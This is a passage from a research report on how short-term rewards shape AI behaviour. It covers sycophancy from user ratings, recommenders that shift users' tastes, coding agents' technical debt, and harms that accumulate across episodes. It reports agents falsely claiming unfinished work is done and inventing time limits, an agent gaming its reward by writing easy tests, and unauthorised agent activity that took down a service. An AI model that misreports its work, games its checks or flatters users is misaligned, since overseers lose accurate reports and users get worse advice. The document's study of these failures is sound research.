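MONA relies on an overseer who considers later consequences before scoring an action. Many deployed systems instead learn from the immediate reactions of ordinary users. Someone chatting with an assistant may click a thumbs-up as soon as a reply appears. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, articles or products people see, can record a click within seconds. Any effect on the person's marriage, savings or opinions comes later.

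Users' favourable reactions can mislead training when they come before a sensible-sounding plan goes wrong. Users can also misjudge a reply that is already flawed, because it flatters them or because they can't tell that a claim is false. Later results can correct both errors, so if delayed feedback improves a system, the timing of the earlier feedback may not have been the main problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

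On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement and praise *sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included more recent data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

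The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted positively. Immediate reactions therefore misled the company in its decision to release the model, and probably distorted the training too.

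By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier in the same week as the longer account. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

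The longer account doesn't fit this explanation neatly. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning rates the model's responses to a prompt, and this appears to include the primary signal. If so, the signal that had been restraining sycophancy also scored single replies, and the update shifted weight towards a worse score of the same kind. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects.

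### Liking the advice and acting on it

An experiment shows more directly how ratings can reward harmful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Some talked to a version that endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others to a less sycophantic one.

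People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its replies about 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. If developers trained an assistant on these ratings, it would learn the sycophancy that made people less willing to make up. But the researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation, so they don't know what happened to the relationships.

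The same team tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from an online forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of these cases.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Later measurements vary with the subject and the kind of sycophancy. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to examine conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. The classifier rated Claude sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

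The rate also depends on how people access the model. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent posts from the same forum to four models through their public websites and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. They looked for four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of the situation, and siding with whichever party to a conflict was asking.

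| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic through the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek took the side of both parties to the same conflict 82.3 per cent of the time through the API, compared with 43 per cent on the website, a large difference that its average doesn't show. Companies may give models extra instructions on their websites that make them warmer, but the study couldn't identify the cause of the difference. Training on people's reactions is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for what users see. The rates also include some ordinary tact, since softening criticism is sometimes right.

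Open flattery may have become less common. Klem and Peters cite an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy on a scale up to 3. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and the newer GPT-5 0.78.

### When sycophancy appears in training

If immediate ratings were the main source of sycophancy, sycophancy should increase sharply when developers start training on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model after it learned to predict text, after it learned from example replies, and after *preference training*, in which a model learns to favour the kind of reply raters prefer.

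Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It reduced sycophancy in another four and made no difference in one. After learning from example replies but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent as high as they would be after it. When the models had only learned to predict text, all three sided with the user more than 70 per cent of the time in a test of agreement with users' opinions.

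This is good evidence against blaming ratings for most sycophancy, at least in small open models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, because OpenAI trained it using clicks from its own users, and sycophancy became noticeably worse after a single update. Ratings might also have an indirect effect. If developers train a new model on example replies from an assistant that learned from ratings, the new model can pick up that assistant's habits before its own preference training begins.

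### Judging advice after seeing the result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters learn how a chatbot's advice turned out before they judge it. In their main task, a shopper asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each product, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it. In two other tasks, the chatbot gives advice on restaurants and online courses.

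A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and the rater. With immediate feedback, it compared two conversations just after deciding what to buy. With hindsight, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the shopper's requirements. The researchers scored the actual benefit to the shopper as follows:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
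- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

They trained the chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with PPO and with DPO, a method that learns directly from the compared pairs. Satisfaction here runs from −1 to 1:

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
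| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the shoppers bought something unsuitable, because no other result scores below 0. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of them did.

A rater who judges immediately has to guess the outcome, and the chatbot can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating. In the simulation, the chatbot's description doesn't change a product's real features, so a false claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers the rating. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. PPO training still produced a benefit of 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

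Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead the rater needs to see. If the rater sees N steps of results, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R/(1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 3.1R for 10 steps and 0.05R for 50.

The researchers then tested two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again:

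| Chatbot trained with | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, even though one led people to much worse decisions. A company that collected ratings only at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

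However, hindsight gave the rater missing information as well as more time, so the improvement didn't necessarily come from a longer horizon. The claim about 8K resolution was already false when the chatbot made it, and a rater who could see the list of features could have marked it down immediately. Feedback based on real outcomes can also bring back the incentive for tricks that increase reward later, as Farquhar and colleagues found in their loan experiment.

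### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A chatbot can be honest and still give a poor answer because it answers too soon. Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how to treat capitals or common words. If the chatbot guesses and writes the program, it looks more helpful than if it asks, but asking may lead to a better program.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for its estimated effect on the conversation. A language model plays the user for up to w further turns, and the reward is the average of this score over the simulated conversations:

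score = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

When the window w is 0, the score covers the conversation only up to the current reply. The researchers compared this setting with windows of one, two and three turns on a document-writing task. They also tested rewards based on task success alone and on a judge's rating of immediate helpfulness. The models trained with a window of at least one turn wrote documents closer to the intended ones, gave users less to read and got higher ratings for interactivity.

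The comparison with w = 0 comes close to isolating the effect of the horizon, because the score has the same parts in each case. But with w = 0, the score is a poor measure of even the immediate value of some replies. A clarifying question, for example, contains no document to grade, so it gets no credit for task success. The comparison also covers only one task and uses simulated users.

CollabLLM's headline gains come from a different comparison, with an untrained model told to ask questions. Its task performance was 18.5 per cent higher on average and its interactivity 46.3 per cent higher. The absolute improvements in performance were small, with accuracy on mathematics problems rising from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent and the pass rate on coding problems from 11 to 13 per cent.

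In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people took to finish their documents by 10.4 per cent, compared with the original model. No participant used a model trained on next-turn rewards, so the study can't show how much the longer horizon contributed.

Looking ahead also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it directly answered only 72 per cent of clear questions, down from 90 per cent.

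### Recommenders that change what people want

A system that plans over many interactions may learn to do better by changing the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this in a simulation where users' tastes changed in response to what a recommender showed them. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so the recommender could get more engagement from them.

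A myopic recommender maximised immediate engagement, and a long-term one maximised engagement over a series of interactions. The researchers measured how well the chosen items matched users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions that maximised all three measures with equal weight:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
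|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, all three measures | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards items that didn't suit their original tastes. The myopic one moved them in the same direction, but less far. When the objective included all three measures, however, the long-term recommender matched users' original tastes better than either myopic version.

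Short objectives don't reliably prevent such changes, as the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues also showed.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would be rewarded for changing people's tastes. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice. Their simulation also can't show whether clicks predict later satisfaction. It defines engagement as an item's value to the user at the time, so it has no equivalent of a video that someone watches eagerly and later regrets.

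Protecting people's original tastes also has a drawback. A recommender with that objective would be less likely to introduce a listener to a kind of music she would come to love.

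## Do coding agents rewarded for the task in hand leave costs for later?

Bad code can take months to cause trouble, whereas a shopper who buys the wrong television finds out soon afterwards. The person who then has to fix the code may not have written any of it.

Developers can score a coding agent within minutes by running automated tests on its program, and most public benchmarks do this. The tests don't measure how hard the program will be to change later. Chen, Xu and colleagues point out in *SWE-CI* (2026) that a brittle fix with hard-coded values can pass the same tests as a clean design. They also cite estimates that maintenance accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of software's lifetime cost. If short-term objectives lead agents to neglect later costs, the code they write should therefore show it. However, companies reveal little about how they reward their coding agents, so outsiders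 can only guess how far those rewards go beyond passing tests.

### Technical debt and how researchers measure it

Software is *maintainable* if people can change it efficiently without breaking it. *Technical debt* consists of design choices that save effort now but make later changes harder or even impossible. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured maintainability by timing developers as they added a feature to another developer's code. Other researchers give the later change to an AI agent and count how often it succeeds.

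*Static analysis*, in which software scans the code without running it, takes less work. It can count duplicated lines, flag suspicious patterns or calculate *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent routes through a function. Functions with many branches tend to be harder to understand, but a high count is only a sign that the code will take more work later.

### Agents that extend their own code

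*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agents saw the new specification and their existing code, but not the tests or their earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then more elaborate search patterns, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that has scattered Python-specific rules through its first version has to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

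The researchers measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. They also measured *structural erosion*, which is high when a few complicated functions contain most of a program's complexity. Each function has a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function weighs 120 and the small ones weigh 12 each, or 120 together, so erosion is 50 per cent. Erosion rises if an agent keeps adding branches to the large function, even when every test passes.

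Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. One function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote a separate, identical pair of branches for each of seven options. Erosion rose in only 53 per cent of 473 open-source Python projects over their histories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19 respectively.

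These projects are an imperfect comparison, because their developers were solving different problems and a stage in the benchmark isn't the same amount of work as the interval between two sampled versions of a project. The benchmark also doesn't show that messy code made the agents fail. The best agent passed all the tests at only 14.8 per cent of stages, and success rates fell as the problems went on, but the later stages may have been harder. Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark, now called *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which carries agents' code forward across 98 milestones. Pass rates in that benchmark fell from 80 to 38 per cent.

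The agents in SWE-CI start from code that people wrote. Each of its 100 tasks covers an average of 233 days in the history of a real project. One agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and another changes the code, for up to 20 rounds. If aᵢ is the share of the gap to the final version that the agents have closed after round i, their score over n rounds is

score = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γⁿaₙ)/(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

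aᵢ is negative if the agents have broken more than they have fixed. Here γ is at least 1, and any value above 1 makes later rounds count for more, the reverse of ordinary discounting. Suppose one pair of agents has closed 60 per cent of the gap after each of three rounds, and another has closed 30, 60 and then 80 per cent. The first pair scores higher with γ = 1 (0.60 to 0.57), but the second scores higher with γ = 2 (0.67 to 0.60).

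Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and found that each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. As γ rose, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax dropped in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed. The researchers guess that companies' training strategies explain this pattern, but didn't test this. A model can also get a good late score because it is skilled at solving difficult problems, whatever the state of the earlier code.

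### The same change on two versions of the code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the earlier code's quality from that of the later task's difficulty. They removed the contents of some functions from real projects, had agents write replacements, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then had to make the same further change twice, starting once from the agent-written functions and once from the human originals.

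The experiment used four models and 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Agents did worse when building on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average difference across all 16 was about 4 points. Differences were largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and smallest for fixing bugs.

The complexity and length of the earlier code didn't predict when it would cause a failure, but whether the agent had changed how a function handled errors or bad input was a better predictor. For example, the agent's version might return an empty value where the human version reported an error. Both versions pass the current tests, but a later feature may rely on the error. When only one version led to success, the odds that it was the human version were 83 per cent higher if the agent had made such a change.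 Static measures such as erosion may therefore miss some of the most important later problems.

This design may favour human code because people wrote the tests for the later change in a project that already contained the human-written functions. A harmless difference in the agent's version could make those tests fail. The experiment also covers only one later change, made by an agent, so it doesn't show whether problems accumulate over many changes or affect human developers too.

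### Developers who inherit the code

Borg and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 people, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Those with an assistant typically took 30.7 per cent less time. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new participants one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. They found no significant difference between programs written with and without an assistant in how long the extension took or in the quality of the result.

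This is good evidence that this kind of tool does not make code much harder to maintain. With 75 people, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a modest one. It also ran mainly in late 2024, before agents that write whole features were common, and developers who used an assistant still did much of the design.

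The AI-evaluation organisation METR found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared project, would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The tests therefore miss much of what maintainers want, but maintainers can reject code for reasons unrelated to later costs. The agents also could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally would.

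### Evidence from working projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared changes in these projects with those over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted Cursor. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this increase disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 42 per cent, and both stayed high. Code duplication didn't change significantly.

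Much of the increase came from having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for the size and pace of each project, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9 per cent. Projects that became more complex added less code afterwards. The researchers suggest that training may favour passing tests over readability, but the study can't isolate the effect of training because the developers chose to adopt Cursor and used it in unknown ways.

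Patel and colleagues cite several analyses of public code that found more duplication and more rewriting of existing code as AI assistants spread. Other changes in software development over the same period could also have contributed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 802 developers at one company during a "2x mandate" for AI use, provides evidence against such delayed costs. Each developer's output of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code, grew to 1.8 times its earlier level. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew only 1.4 times, so they became about a fifth less common relative to output. If agents had been leaving a lot of serious breakage, reverts should have grown faster than output. The company accepted the same share of pull requests as before, and it accepted those written by AI as often as others of similar size.

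But duplicated or badly organised code is rarely reverted, because it usually works. Acceptance had also become a weaker check on quality, because the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The paper warns that acceptance rates are a poor guide to quality when review becomes lenient or automated.

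*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in public projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in repositories active throughout. A human reviewer can reject a fragile design before other code depends on it, much as MONA's overseer can mark down an action before its effects occur. Without review, a fragile design that passes its tests can be merged.

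### Unfinished work that looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes another way agents leave work to others. On large tasks with loose specifications, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped the difficult parts and then claimed to have finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the agent would call it a documented limitation or cite a time limit that didn't exist. If Greenblatt asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. He found Opus 4.6 better, but it still had the problem.

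Greenblatt suspects that training on tasks that are hard to check rewarded agents for leaving out the parts where they might visibly fail. But he is often unsure whether a failure comes from bad incentives or lack of ability, and he notes that agents could also learn to stop early because of a penalty for long answers or the risk of running out of context. His account is one researcher's experience and includes no failure rates. He mostly used the models on unusually difficult work, and he expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming when the user follows along closely.

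The work is already incomplete when the agent claims to have finished, so a careful grader could penalise the agent immediately. An objective with a longer time horizon would help only if someone noticed the gap later, for example when another developer tried to use the missing part.

### Is the short objective to blame?

All this evidence comes from agents that companies had already trained. Researchers could compare the agents' code with human code, but not with code from otherwise identical agents trained on a longer-term objective, so several other explanations remain possible.

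One possible explanation is limited context. An agent may duplicate a function because it hasn't read the file that contains the original, and agents in SlopCodeBench began each stage with no record of the reasons for their earlier design choices. But limited context doesn't easily explain why an agent would write seven identical pairs of branches within one function. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the differences appeared after agents had rewritten only three or four functions on average.

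Another possibility is that agents are bad at design. The steady improvement of newer models on SWE-CI fits this explanation. However, Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad coding patterns for the agent to avoid, and it made a large difference:

| Model | Erosion, standard prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Stages passed, standard prompt | Stages passed, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
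| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the quality prompt, two of the models had less erosion than the average human project (0.34), so they could write better-organised code than they did by default. But the prompt mostly didn't stop quality from declining as the stages went on. The agents may lack the skill to design a program for requirements that haven't arrived yet, which is harder than avoiding a list of bad patterns.

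GPT 5.5 also passed fewer stages when it wrote cleaner code. If writing cleaner code makes an agent pass fewer tests, training on tests alone will discourage clean code, in line with the argument about short objectives. But an agent that isn't skilled enough to write code that is both clean and correct would also pass fewer stages when it wrote cleaner code, whatever its training.

Coding agents may also leave costs for later because users ask only for code that works now. The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench told agents only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software their solution needed. Many developers who use coding agents want a working feature quickly, and an agent that gives them one is following instructions. If this is the main cause, training agents on a longer-term objective might change little unless users also asked for code that lasts.

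Finally, agents may have learned these habits from people. Models learn to program partly by predicting human code, and more than half of the human projects in SlopCodeBench became more eroded over time. Yang and colleagues tested a similar explanation for sycophancy by measuring it before and after preference training. Researchers could likewise measure how maintainable a model's code is before and after training the model to pass tests.

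### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A more direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same context and instructions, and vary only the reward:

| Copy | Reward |
|---|---|
| A | Tests on the current task |
| B | The same tests, plus a separate agent's success at a later change to the code |
| C | The same tests, plus a reviewer's immediate forecast of how easy the code will be to change |

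Researchers would then have other developers and agents extend the code that each copy wrote for new projects. If copy A's code was harder to extend than the original model's, training on tests would be at least part of the cause. If copy B's code was easier to extend than copy A's, counting later results would help. If copy C's code was as easy to extend as copy B's, a good forecast of later results could replace waiting for them. Repeating the comparison with more context, a more capable model or a request for speed would show how much each of the other explanations contributes.

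Copy B's choice would depend on how much weight its reward gives to later success. Suppose a quick patch passes today's tests 90 per cent of the time and leads to a successful later change 50 per cent of the time, while a cleaner design has rates of 88 and 60 per cent. Copy A earns more from the quick patch. Copy B earns more from the cleaner design if a later success is worth more than a fifth of a success today, because the design adds 10 percentage points to the later success rate and takes only 2 from today's.

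Chen and colleagues' score and Patel and colleagues' two-step tasks could both provide a reward of this kind, but the researchers used them only to evaluate existing models. The closest training results come from other settings. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot gave better advice after training on simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues' coding agent, however, learned to write easy tests when its reward for the first step included its success at the second. Copy B might find a similar shortcut, such as leaving hints for the agent that makes the later change. To guard against this, researchers would have to keep the first agent from accessing the later task and its tests, and check that its code was also easier for people to change.

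## Can harm be small in each episode and large in total?

Harm can build up across separate episodes, with too little in each for anyone to notice. Technical debt, by contrast, builds up inside one program, where somebody eventually has to deal with it. Designers usually assign rewards, run tests and set safety limits one episode at a time, but the total damage depends on how many episodes there are and how many copies of the agent run at once.

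### Rare accidents and shared loads

Suppose the pump agent works in many factories, and each day-long episode has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in n episodes is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Episodes | Chance of at least one accident | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
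| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | 100 |

With 10,000 factories, the company would reach 100,000 episodes in ten days and 10 million in less than three years. Yet testers who ran 1,000 episodes would miss the danger 99 times out of 100. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 episodes without an accident.

Copies of one agent may not fail independently, because they share the same weaknesses. For a given risk per episode, the expected number of accidents stays the same, but the accidents may cluster. The company could then go longer without an accident and later have accidents in 50 factories on the same day.

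Suppose instead that each agent sends one request a second to a server that can handle 500,000 a second. A single agent uses 0.0002 per cent of the capacity and harms nobody. A million agents send twice as many requests as the server can handle, and it fails for all of them. Unlike a rare accident, this failure would never appear in tests of single agents, however many were run. To find it, testers have to run many agents together or add up their requests.

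OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar failure in July 2026, when sustained activity by the company's agents, some of it unauthorised, knocked out an internal service for installing software.

### What training on single episodes can correct

Training responds to average reward over many episodes, so it can discourage even a very rare harm. Suppose a shortcut earns the pump agent 2 extra points but has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident that loses the agent 1,000,000 points before midnight. That risk lowers the shortcut's average reward by 10 points, leaving it 8 points below the safe method. Training can also discourage a tiny but certain harm. If two repairs otherwise earn the same reward but one does 0.01 points of damage, the other has the higher average.

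When harms add up, the total is the average per episode multiplied by the number of episodes. An agent that maximises its average daily reward therefore makes the same trade-offs as one that maximises its total reward over all 10 million days, provided each day's reward accounts for that day's harm.

The agent also has to learn about the accident. If it takes the shortcut in every one of 50,000 training episodes, there is a 61 per cent chance that no accident happens, in which case the shortcut looks 2 points better. Engineers can reduce this problem by penalising an early sign of danger, such as an overheating motor.

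### What a longer horizon adds, and what it misses

Some harms begin only when a total passes a threshold. Suppose the pump agent can gain 1 point a day by pouring a litre of used solvent down the factory drain. The drain's filter fails the night after it has absorbed 300 litres, losing 1,000 points. An agent whose objective ends at midnight pours away a litre every day, including the 300th, because the failure never falls within an episode. An agent whose objective covers the whole year stops at 299 litres, because one more would gain 1 point and lose 1,000.

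Now suppose that 1,000 factories drain into the same river, and the fish die if it receives more than 100,000 litres of solvent in a year. Each agent with a year-long objective still pours away 299 litres. If it considers only the effect of its own solvent, it finds no danger, but together the factories release 299,000 litres. Extending the objective to ten years wouldn't help, because the agent would still lack information about the other factories.

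An outside body can track the total harm so that the agent doesn't have to. If a river authority adds up the solvent released and charges each factory more than 1 point per litre, even an agent whose objective ends at midnight will stop releasing it, because the agent needs to know only the charge.

### Limits per episode and over a lifetime

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives costs as well as rewards, and it looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected cost within a limit. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) uses this formulation. A limit on expected cost can still allow rare disasters. For example, a limit of 1 per episode allows an accident with a cost of 100,000 if it happens in at most 1 in 100,000 episodes.

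An agent that is still learning will sometimes exceed the limit, so researchers also measure violations over many episodes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) compares two ways to do this. One adds up the differences from the limit, so a low-cost episode can make up for a high-cost one. The other adds up only the excesses. With a limit of 1 litre a day, they give different results:

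| Expected litres on four days | Sum of differences from the limit | Sum of excesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) sums the differences between each episode's harm and the limit, so safer episodes can offset harmful ones. That suits a river where only the yearly total matters, but not a robot that can break. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the limit to every episode, and gives the example of a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies a limit to every step, so the agent can't offset harm at one step with safer steps in the same episode. It still allows some violations while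 the agent explores.

Guarantees about constraint violations often concern the average per episode. The goal in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) is a total violation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Suppose the total after T episodes is √T. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 episodes, the average violation falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total rises from 100 to 1,000. The falling average is much less reassuring if the damage is permanent than if it heals between episodes.

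Even an agent that never exceeds a limit of 1 litre of waste per episode can release a million litres in a million episodes. To cap the lifetime total, designers have to set a fixed allowance and either carry the remainder from one episode to the next or divide the allowance in advance. If the river can take 100,000 litres a year, each of 1,000 factories could release 100. But if the company opens another 1,000 factories, it has to halve each factory's share.

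### Can a harm be too small to count?

A limit on harm in each run often comes with a threshold below which nobody investigates. Philosophers have debated whether people may ignore such small effects. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million or less. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe would happen about every ten days on average.

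In a similar example from Parfit, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay 1,000 other people by two seconds each. The delays total 33 minutes, which may be far more than the driver saves. A rule that ignored delays of under five seconds per person would allow every car journey, even though together the journeys would make everyone late.

Harms that nobody can perceive are more controversial. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) gives the examples of the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly had slight effects on many people who felt nothing. In Parfit's example, each of 1,000 torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current to 1,000 victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that people should ask whether an act belongs to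 a set of acts that together do harm.

In the overloaded server example, if any one of the million agents stopped, the other 999,999 would still overload the server. If we judged each agent by the difference it makes, we would therefore find none of them at fault.

In *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew his claim and decided that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan also defends judging acts singly, but by their expected effects. His example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Each customer has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is one more chicken ordered.

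The same calculation can apply to the server. Suppose its capacity is unknown, and each extra agent has a one-in-a-million chance of overloading it. If a failure loses 10 million points, adding an agent loses 10 points on average. A safety limit that treats one-in-a-million risks as zero would not account for this loss.

But if everyone knows that the server will fail whatever one agent does, that agent's expected effect is zero. Kagan accepts this consequence for customers who somehow know that their purchase won't trigger an order. A company that trains one policy for a million copies, by contrast, decides for all of them at once, so it can compare what happens with all their requests and with none.

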